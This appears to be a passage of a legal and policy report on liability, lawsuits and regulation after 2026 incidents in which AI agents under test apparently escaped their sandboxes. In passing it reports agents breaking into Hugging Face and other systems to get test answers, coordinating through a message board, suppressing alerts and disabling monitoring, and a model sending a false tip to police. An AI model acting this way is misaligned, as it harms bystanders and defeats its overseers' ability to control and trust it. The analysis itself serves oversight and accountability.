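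The post that began the online discussion goes further, proposing that whoever deploys an AI be liable for its actions "as if the company itself took those actions", in criminal as well as civil law, and that the law treat the AI's intent as the company's. Under that rule, OpenAI would be guilty of hacking Hugging Face. One reader answered that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay for the stitches, but that the law shouldn't act as if the owner had done the biting. That seems right, because a court can award the victim compensation under a civil rule without deciding what an AI agent intended.

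A compensation fund is another way to pay victims without proof of fault. Since 1988 a US federal programme has paid people injured by common vaccines, using a tax on each dose. A similar fund, with contributions from frontier developers, could handle small claims cheaply. But if every developer paid the same rate, the fund would not reward the careful ones.

### Losses larger than the company's assets

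Liability gives a company little reason to prevent a disaster that it could never pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, risks causing $200 billion in harm, and can choose among three levels of safety measures. The table shows the calculation under strict liability. The developer's expected loss is the chance of the disaster multiplied by $5 billion, because it can't lose more than it has.

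| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Company's expected loss | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

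The company saves money by choosing the basic measures, but the comprehensive measures are much better for society. Precautions and expected harm total $400 million with the comprehensive measures and $2.01 billion with the basic ones.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better in this situation, since a company can escape liability by taking enough care. If a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable, the company would rather spend $50 million on them than bear a total cost of $60 million with the basic ones. But on these figures negligence law couldn't make it choose the comprehensive measures, because they cost $200 million and a company that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100 million.

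OpenAI and Anthropic are much larger than this imaginary company and could pay for a breach like July's many times over. But they might not be able to pay for a disaster, such as an agent disabling hospitals or power grids. Ramakrishnan also worries that a developer facing a ruinous claim might gamble on building a more powerful model even faster, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### Punitive damages for near misses

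*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes larger punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to deal with uninsurable disasters. A company that caused a smaller accident would also pay for having risked a much larger one, because it might be unable to pay after the disaster itself.

Suppose that one kind of failure causes a $200 billion disaster for every 100 accidents that each cost $5 million. If courts added $2 billion in punitive damages to each small accident, developers would on average pay for the disaster as well. Unlike ordinary compensation, this proposal would take account of the further damage that the July attack could have done.

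Present law makes such awards very difficult. California allows punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud, which can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety, but it requires clear and convincing evidence. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 400 times the compensation. The court later ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, so punishing a laboratory for a disaster that never happened would be harder still. Legislators might avoid some of these limits by creating a penalty payable to the state, but somebody would still have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and most of the evidence would come from the laboratory.

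### Insurance and Anthropic's warning to investors

Compulsory insurance could increase the amount a company has at stake. Weil and colleagues compare it to mandatory car insurance, which guarantees some money for victims. If insurers charge careful developers less, developers also have a reason to take precautions.

Insurance could be useful even if it covered only part of the disaster. In the example above, moving from advanced to comprehensive measures costs another $150 million and reduces the chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points. The extra spending pays for itself once the company's assets and insurance together exceed $37.5 billion. This assumes that the insurer can see which measures the company has taken and sets the premium accordingly. For internal tests, the insurer would need access to the sandbox and the logs.

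Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and they have very few claims involving escaped agents. Developers also keep changing their models, so last year's claims may be of little use for predicting next year's risk. Weil and colleagues add that many businesses may depend on the same few models, in which case one fault could produce many claims at once. They think the worst disasters, with damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, may be impossible to insure.

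Insurers have been cautious so far. The standard American business liability policy doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so it probably wouldn't cover much of the harm in the 2026 incidents. Since January 2026, the organisation that drafts the industry's standard wording has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The victim's own cyber insurance may be more useful. An insurer that pays a hacked company's costs can usually sue whoever caused them, and it may be more willing to sue a large AI developer than a small company would be.

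The nuclear industry shows how legislators can handle a risk that is too large for ordinary insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators carry private insurance and must contribute to a common pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the Act caps liability at about that amount. An AI pool would have fewer members to share the cost, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Escapes like those of 2026 cost far less, and an insurer could cover them with a modest limit.

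Anthropic discussed these risks when it applied to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). One is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and told investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

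Anthropic warned that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, and that its contracts might not protect it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company had already called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question by the end of September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

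Companies describe risks broadly before selling shares, partly because investors can sue over omitted risks, so these statements aren't admissions. But a victim of a future test could cite the filing as evidence that Anthropic foresaw this kind of harm. Contracts would help the company even less in such a case, because a stranger whose computers an agent breaks into never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

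### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a defined standard. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. If a company's cybersecurity programme follows a recognised framework, the company has a defence against tort claims that blame a breach on its poor security. A similar law for AI tests could protect laboratories that met a containment standard and warned victims promptly.

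This would give laboratories the certainty that negligence law lacks, and a reason to adopt the standard early. But any protection for AI companies is politically contentious. Tucker reports that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told legislators that the laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it. A safe harbour is narrower than an exemption because a company has to meet the standard to qualify, but the victim of a laboratory that met it would still get nothing. The standard could also fall behind the technology. Courts normally treat compliance with regulations as a minimum, and van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislators to be careful about making it a complete defence.

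A safe harbour that blocked only punitive damages would avoid most of these problems. The laboratory would still compensate its victims, but it would know in advance how to avoid the largest awards.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider the reverse, increasing liability for companies that fall short. A developer that caused a catastrophe could owe extra damages if it had failed to use a precaution that a comparable developer was already using and that might have prevented the harm. Its directors and officers could also be personally liable. Under such a rule, once one laboratory had a monitor that blocked suspicious commands, the others would risk extra liability if they didn't. The proposal covers only catastrophes, so it wouldn't have applied to the 2026 incidents unless legislators had set the threshold much lower.

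### Less testing and less disclosure

If laboratories had to pay for every escape, they might test less. That would sometimes be good, for example if a laboratory used fewer agents in each experiment. But the public would be worse off if laboratories stopped testing whether their models can hack. Laboratories already have commercial reasons to test less. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position.

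Where strict liability would discourage activities that benefit the public, Shavell and Weil would keep it and subsidise those activities. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could design precise enough subsidies for released models, which have countless uses. Tests are simpler, because a government could pay for secure test facilities or require certain tests by law, as the EU AI Act does for the most capable models it covers. The objection that strict liability discourages useful activity is also much weaker for training runs, because developers need them to make their products and would do them anyway.

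The effect on disclosure is harder to predict. One participant in the online discussion pointed out that no-fault liability would remove one reason for companies to avoid gathering evidence of risk, the fear that it might prove them careless. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem at best. Evidence of carelessness would still matter for punitive damages, and evidence that a model had caused harm would become more damaging, because the victim would need little else to win. This matters especially for tests, since a transcript on the company's server may be the only evidence connecting it to a break-in. Under strict liability, Anthropic would have had little defense against a claim over any further incident it found in its wider search.

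Strict liability could also reduce the information that comes out in court. A plaintiff who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less reason to question staff under oath, so Hugging Face might receive compensation without anyone learning who approved the restart on July 7. Ramakrishnan accepts a similar drawback in a rule that would let juries infer negligence when a model clearly malfunctions. He thinks it is arguably unfair to make victims with good claims pay for investigations that mainly benefit others.

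To encourage disclosure, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider making developers pay extra damages if they fail to discover or report harm they caused. A developer that searched its records and told the victims would then owe less than one that kept quiet. But the incentive works only if the developer expects someone to find out, and victims don't always notice a break-in.

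## Lawsuits and investigations by public authorities

A public authority can act when the victim doesn't sue. It can demand a company's records before going to court, and it can sometimes stop a dangerous practice before anyone gets hurt. Since the Hugging Face breach, several US states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, have used powers much older than AI agents. They had few newer laws to use instead. A comprehensive AI bill is before Congress but has not passed, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, probably didn't cover the breach.

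### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officers act to end a public nuisance.

In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's published report describes finding Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and warning the company. In both versions, the discovery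 came days after the attack.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If OpenAI did say this, the state can use the statement against it in court. But it isn't clear what counted as losing control. The total might include both an agent that opened a forbidden website and one that broke into a company. It also matters when OpenAI discovered each incident, because one discovered in September is not evidence of what its staff knew when they restarted the evaluations on July 7.

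California and OpenAI also disagree about whether the company has cooperated with the state's investigation. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a formal demand for information, served on September 30. Bonta now alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information.

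No court appears to have ruled on the dispute over the subpoenas. A company may have good reasons to object to a broad demand, such as keeping unfixed security flaws secret. The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get the records, because the state can now question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to punish a refusal. The records and testimony might show who approved the July 7 restart and what they had been told.

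Pusateri mainly responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports on the breach and to stronger safeguards. His first point may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it also supports Bonta's claim that the danger was foreseeable, and it is no defence to a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own practices.

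Bonta repeated the main accusations in a newsletter on November 22, as reported in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). As of early December, it appears that OpenAI has not filed a formal answer and the court has made no rulings.

### Safety statements and the unfair competition claim

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and the nonprofit LASST uses this rule to invoke the state's hacking statute in its own suit. To decide whether a practice is unfair, courts often weigh its harm against its usefulness. A fraudulent practice is easier to prove than ordinary fraud, because the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost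 money.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in secure sandboxes and kept experimental tests under strict control. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its *Preparedness Framework*. The known facts give this claim some support, since staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert and nobody at OpenAI noticed the July attack while it was happening.

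The exact wording and date of each statement will matter. A court can check a claim like "we monitor every test continuously", but "we take security seriously" is too vague to be false. OpenAI could argue that some of its statements described released products or future plans, or that its monitoring was continuous because software did it. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. A customer who read about constant oversight would probably have expected something more effective.

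The weakness of the deception theory is that it depends on what a company says. Suppose one laboratory promises to watch every hacking test live and misses a few, while another promises nothing and watches none. Only the first has deceived anybody, even though the second is more dangerous. If the states won, laboratories would therefore have another reason to promise less, besides those they already have under SB 53 and negligence law. But companies probably won't stop making promises altogether, because customers and investors want reassurance.

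A state could argue that silence is deceptive too. California's courts usually accept that argument only if the omission contradicts something the company said or if the company had a duty to disclose the fact. The ban on unfair practices is more useful against a laboratory that said nothing, because it concerns what the laboratory did.

The remedy has a similar problem. A company can stop deceiving people by correcting its statements, without changing its sandboxes. An order based on deception alone might therefore make OpenAI's publications more accurate but leave its tests no safer.

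Bonta is also asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. The two defendants together would owe $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, and about $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 automated actions in the Hugging Face attack did. Courts can also count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

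The state wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and return money or property that it improperly obtained. Neither remedy would necessarily cover Hugging Face's cleanup costs, because OpenAI did not gain from them.

### How a state proves a public nuisance

Blocked roads and polluted rivers are typical examples of a traditional public nuisance. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about street gangs, California's Supreme Court added that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. The state must also show that the defendant helped to create the problem.

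Governments have since used the doctrine against companies that sold harmful products, with mixed results. Ten Californian cities and counties won a case over lead paint, which can damage children's brains. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible because they or their predecessors had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The trial judge had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a cleanup fund. The appeals court limited the fund to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

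Rhode Island won a similar case before a jury, but the state's highest court overturned the verdict in 2008, partly because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children.

Courts also split in the opioid cases, which concerned addictive painkillers. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance law to the making and selling of lawful products. The same year, a California judge ruled for four drug companies because local governments hadn't proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions. But in 2022 a federal judge held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for its part in San Francisco's opioid crisis, after its pharmacists had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks. Walgreens later settled for $230 million.

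In *The Misuse of Public Nuisance Actions*, Payne and Nix (2020) consider public nuisance doctrine unsuitable for large policy problems such as opioids and lead paint. They wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, but Oklahoma's judges had a similar worry about taking over decisions that belong to legislators.

California's case against OpenAI avoids the problem that defeated Rhode Island. OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers and could have stopped them at any time. It hadn't sold them to anyone, so the case looks more like a factory polluting a river than a company selling paint. Causation is also simpler than in the opioid cases, where doctors and pharmacists made decisions between the marketing and the harm. If the court requires the kind of knowledge that mattered in the lead paint case, the state can point to the warnings in May and June.

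It may be harder to show that OpenAI's tests affected a considerable number of people. The main attack hit one company and some of its users. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. Bonta therefore also relies on other incidents, including attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases with health information. He also warns of harm to power grids, hospitals and banks, as Barmann reports, but no such harm has happened.

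Courts can sometimes act before a disaster. For example, a store of explosives in the middle of a city may be a public nuisance even if it never blows up. But a judge would want evidence that the danger is serious and still exists. OpenAI's best argument is probably that it has since isolated its frontier training from the live internet and improved its monitoring. Bonta can respond by citing OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

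OpenAI could also point to the tests' public benefits. These are a good argument against banning the tests but a weaker one against requiring better isolation, because a court could order OpenAI to run the tests more safely without stopping them.

The nuisance claim seems less likely to succeed than the claim about safety statements, mainly because a court would have to accept a broad threat to internet users as a public nuisance. But winning it would matter more, because the state could ask for an order that changes how OpenAI runs its tests, whatever the company has promised about them.

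### Florida and Alabama

Florida had sued OpenAI before the breach. On June 1, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed ten claims against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. One claim concerns OpenAI's statements about safety, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, Boone reports.

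On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a much broader remedy, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The request would also keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports Uthmeier's argument that the company can't properly regulate its own technology. He filed the request in a state court in Highlands County, in rural central Florida.

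To get a temporary injunction, a party normally has to show that it will probably win the case and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. The court also considers the public interest. Florida's June suit is mainly about how ChatGPT treats users, but the injunction would stop work on models that nobody outside OpenAI uses yet, so a judge may decide that it goes well beyond the original claims. OpenAI can also object to a county court in Florida controlling research in San Francisco. As of early December, the court does not appear to have granted the request.

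If the court granted the request, the order would cover training and testing more directly than any AI law now in force in the United States. It would also stop far more than the hacking tests that went wrong, including work with no obvious connection to them. California's request for safeguards seems to fit the danger better.

Alabama's first step was to join 14 other states on August 3 in a letter telling OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach (Knowles, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, 2026). *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the letter also asked OpenAI to stop its advanced hacking evaluations until it could show that it controlled them responsibly. A letter can't force a company to stop testing, but a company that deletes evidence after receiving one risks serious penalties in a later lawsuit.

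Alabama followed up with a subpoena on August 24. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, is investigating whether OpenAI's safeguards violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, but he has not sued. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes a "massive" data breach. On September 18, Knowles's *Katherine Robertson* (2026) reported a complaint that OpenAI had not handed over everything the state wanted.

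A state can issue a subpoena without proving that a company broke the law, so it can investigate even a test that harmed nobody. But to win a lawsuit, Alabama would have to connect the breach to consumers. Hugging Face suffered the intrusion, but not because it believed a misleading statement from OpenAI. Alabama's better argument is that people chose to use ChatGPT partly because they trusted OpenAI's claims about safety.

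### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices nationwide. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models.

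For deception, the FTC looks at whether a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. A deception claim has the same weakness as California's claim, although voluntary commitments may reduce it. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that AI companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump in early October. If a company publicly promises to follow a framework and doesn't, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deceptive.

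A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency bring an unfairness claim against a hotel company whose poor security had allegedly exposed customers' data to hackers. The statute protects "consumers", so it could cover people whose data OpenAI's agents took even if they weren't OpenAI's customers. Bystanders such as these can also hardly avoid injury from an unannounced test.

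The words "likely to cause" could cover a near miss. If a laboratory ran thousands of hacking agents with an open internet connection and avoided harm only by luck, the FTC could argue that substantial injury had been likely. The laboratory would answer that the probability of harm in any one run was tiny and that the tests had public benefits. The FTC's case would be strongest if a simple precaution, such as checking the connection, would have removed most of the danger while preserving those benefits.

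The agency's remedies are weaker than its powers of investigation. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, though it can fine one for violating an earlier order. Its orders must also be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because it didn't specify what the company had to do. An order against an AI company would need to list requirements such as blocking internet access or having someone on duty who can stop a run. California's court will face a similar problem if it orders OpenAI to adopt adequate safeguards.

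### Australia and data protection law

American consumer protection law offers little direct help to a victim abroad. By November, Australia's government was planning tougher AI rules in response to the Medicare breach, according to Information Age. Those rules are unlikely to apply retroactively, so any legal action over the June breach would have to rely on existing law, such as the Privacy Act of 1988.

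That Act covers foreign companies that do business in Australia, which probably includes OpenAI. However, its breach-reporting rules are designed for an organisation that loses data, which must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely. In the Medicare case, that duty would fall on the Australian agency, which didn't know about the intrusion. OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report a breach of someone else's system.

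The rules on collecting data may be more useful. A company must collect personal information lawfully and fairly, and it normally needs consent to collect health information. If OpenAI's agent copied patients' records, the regulator could argue that OpenAI had collected them. OpenAI would say that no employee decided to collect them. This defence would be weaker if staff found and kept the records. The maximum penalty for a serious violation is at least A$50 million. But a case about collection would fail if the agent obtained no personal information.

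Since June 2025, Australians have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy without proving financial loss. They must show that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly. A claimant might try to prove recklessness by pointing to what OpenAI's staff learned in May about agents reaching the internet. Only individuals can bring this claim, so the government couldn't use it to recover the cost of its own investigation.

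Many of the same questions arise under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. It regulates companies that decide why and how to use personal data. OpenAI could deny that it decided to take anything from Hugging Face, but it clearly decides what to do with personal data left in its own logs and storage. OpenAI could also argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to a test run entirely in California, although the company serves European customers.

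Where the GDPR applies, regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can claim compensation, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that fear that hacked data will be misused can count as damage. This would help people whose data an agent only copied, since they would struggle to prove a loss in an American negligence case. Regulators may also investigate the hacked company over whether its own security was good enough.

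### The routes compared

The table treats deception, unfairness and nuisance separately where the same authority can use more than one of them.

| Route | Power used | What must be proved | Remedy | Reach into a test that harmed nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: deception | Unfair Competition Law | Statements likely to deceive the public | Order; penalties of up to $2,500 per violation; return of money; surrender of profits | Yes, if the company misdescribed its tests |
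| California: unfair practice | Unfair Competition Law | Broadly, harm that outweighs the practice's usefulness | Same as for deception | Possibly, if the risk was serious |
| California: public nuisance | Civil Code, section 3494 | Substantial and unreasonable interference with many people | Order to end the danger | Possibly, if the danger continues |
| Florida: temporary injunction | Claims in its June suit | Probable success and irreparable harm | Halt to new models without independent guardrails | Yes, if granted, but the suit is mainly about ChatGPT |
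| Alabama: investigation | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | No violation needed for a subpoena; deception for a later suit | Records now; other remedies only after a suit | Yes for the investigation; less likely for a suit |
| FTC: deception or unfairness | Federal Trade Commission Act | Misleading statements, or likely and unavoidable injury to consumers that exceeds the benefits | Order, with fines mainly for later violations | Yes, after a broken promise or a serious near miss |
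| Australia: privacy | Privacy Act | Unlawful handling of personal information; intent or recklessness in an individual's suit | Penalties; compensation | No, unless the agent obtained personal information |
| EU: data protection | GDPR | Unlawful handling of personal data; damage in an individual's claim | Fines; orders; compensation | No, unless the agent obtained personal data |

An authority can use these powers only after it learns about a test. California opened its formal investigation in September, about two months after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies made it public. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a company with weaker monitoring, Bonta might never have had a reason to ask how often OpenAI had lost control of them.

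## The arguments over extending regulation to internal tests

Lawsuits usually begin after someone has noticed the harm, so campaigners, academics and a former member of OpenAI's board want rules that apply inside the laboratory. Such rules can do at least three different things, and a good objection to one kind may not hold for another.

### Permission, containment and reporting

A permission rule lets a public authority decide whether a company may run a test or training programme. A containment rule lets the company go ahead but sets conditions on how, for example by requiring it to block internet access or keep someone on duty who can stop a run. A reporting rule leaves decisions about the test to the company but requires it to tell the authorities or the victims what happened.

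The injunction Florida has requested against OpenAI would work like a permission rule. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) proposes that policymakers oversee the writing of scientific research protocols, mainly on containment. Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) against giving officials a "kill switch" for AI models. Klonick prefers incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for red-teaming and liability for harm to third parties. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) focuses on reporting.

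Some proposals could be either permission rules or reporting rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and at least 17 other groups sent the Senate a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models "before they are deployed, both internally and externally". This would be a permission rule if a model had to pass the examination before staff could use it, or a reporting rule if the company only had to share the results. Either way, the examination would itself be an internal test, so the proposal could mean more testing.

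### The case for covering tests

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer stores it or uses it internally. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or agents could pursue goals that nobody gave them, possibly during training. By contrast, testing before sale makes sense for a car or a toy because the main danger is to the buyer.

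The 2026 incidents support METR's warning about agents, although METR had imagined them sabotaging research or copying themselves to other computers, not breaking into a company's systems for test answers. METR also asked laboratories to test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking roughly that kind of test, so METR's argument supports containment and reporting more than it supports fewer tests.

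Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argue that a company whose AI speeds up its own research gets further ahead of its competitors. It may then release less and keep its best systems to itself, possibly for as long as it uses them. Rules that apply only after release would then cover less and less of the risk. They also looked at how governments regulate dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, and found recurring requirements to evaluate risks, share safety information and limit who may handle the material.

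However, their primer covers two dangers, loss of control and an unnoticed build-up of power, and a hacking test that harms a bystander isn't quite either of them. They also address their recommendations to companies. MacCarthy and Beier want rules on testing itself, and they quote the call for safeguards "behind closed doors" that Toh made for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

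Supporters also point out that companies test their strongest models with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's prototype, for example, ran without the standing instruction to stay within bounds. But the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a rule limited to the most capable unreleased models would not have covered that incident.

METR objected that laboratories put people at risk without their "knowledge or consent", and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, notes in a commentary for Fortune (Toner, 2026) that biological laboratories, finance companies and chemical plants face oversight of what they do internally.

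Lack of consent is a weak argument for regulation by itself, because people don't consent to the risk from passing lorries either, and negligence law deals with that. But someone hit by a lorry knows about it, whereas the first two victims Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed the intrusion. That is a strong reason to require reports, but requiring permission needs further justification. The comparison with pathogens assumes a danger much greater than the stolen data and cleanup costs from the 2026 incidents.

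### Three gaps and why they persist

Kwon and Casper describe three gaps in how laws treat internal deployment. One is unclear scope, since research exemptions and narrow definitions of deployment can exclude internal systems.

Another problem is that laws rely on assessments at fixed times, while internal systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then retrains it a little every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company can call each change too small to disclose. Tests are also done at fixed times, and the danger can also come from a system's surroundings. OpenAI's agents went from leaving a single note for one another in May to coordinating an attack in July, so an assessment in the spring would have missed the message board.

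The remaining problem is a lack of information. A regulator needs to know a system's size and abilities to show that the law covers it, but often can't demand those facts until it has shown that. Kwon and Casper mostly worry about information that companies have and regulators lack, but in 2026 the companies often lacked it too. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, so a duty to report known incidents would have produced no report of it until August. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require companies to look for incidents.

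Kwon and Casper think these gaps persist partly because one system can be a research project and a working tool at once. A broad rule may burden harmless experiments, and a narrow one is easy to evade. Companies also have real trade secrets to protect, and competition discourages them from paying for security that slows them down.

MacCarthy and Beier compare this competition to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone may lose permanently. In September the heads of several leading AI companies said that development needed to slow, but their proposals depend on mutual cooperation and, to some extent, government regulation, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

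### Which objections apply to which rules

The table gives a rough judgement of how much force each common objection has.

| Objection | Permission | Containment | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find dangers | Strong, because approval causes delay | Moderate, because isolation can hide abilities | Weak, unless reports lead to punishment |
| The law should regulate use, not development | Strong | Weak if the test could reach outsiders | Weak |
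| Research and use are hard to separate | Strong | Weak if one rule covers both | Moderate |
| Trade secrets and security | Moderate, because an application describes the test | Weak, unless inspectors visit | Strong, unless reports stay confidential |
| Rivalry with China | Strong if approval is slow | Weak, because isolation also hinders theft | Weak |
| Existing liability is enough | Moderate | Moderate | Weak, because victims may not know whom to sue |

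### Tests as a way of finding danger

The most serious objection to extending regulation is that if the law makes tests of hacking ability slow or legally risky, a dangerous ability may be discovered only after release, when anyone can use it. People who want more oversight share this concern. METR says that laboratories should keep testing models before release.

Finding a danger in testing helps only if the laboratory acts on it. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a possible "breakaway hacking incident" after earlier tests showed that models could escape and attempt real damage. If the report is correct, testing had revealed the hazard, but OpenAI didn't contain it.

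However, this doesn't justify requiring permission for internal tests. If OpenAI had needed approval with a 30-day wait, like the one the EU sets for planned real-world tests of high-risk systems, the evaluations that restarted on July 7 would have had to wait until early August. The authority couldn't have known about the flaw in JFrog's software, though it might have refused approval until OpenAI explained the message board. Many harmless evaluations would have been delayed too. Officials also couldn't approve runs one at a time, since Anthropic's first search alone covered 141,006 of them.

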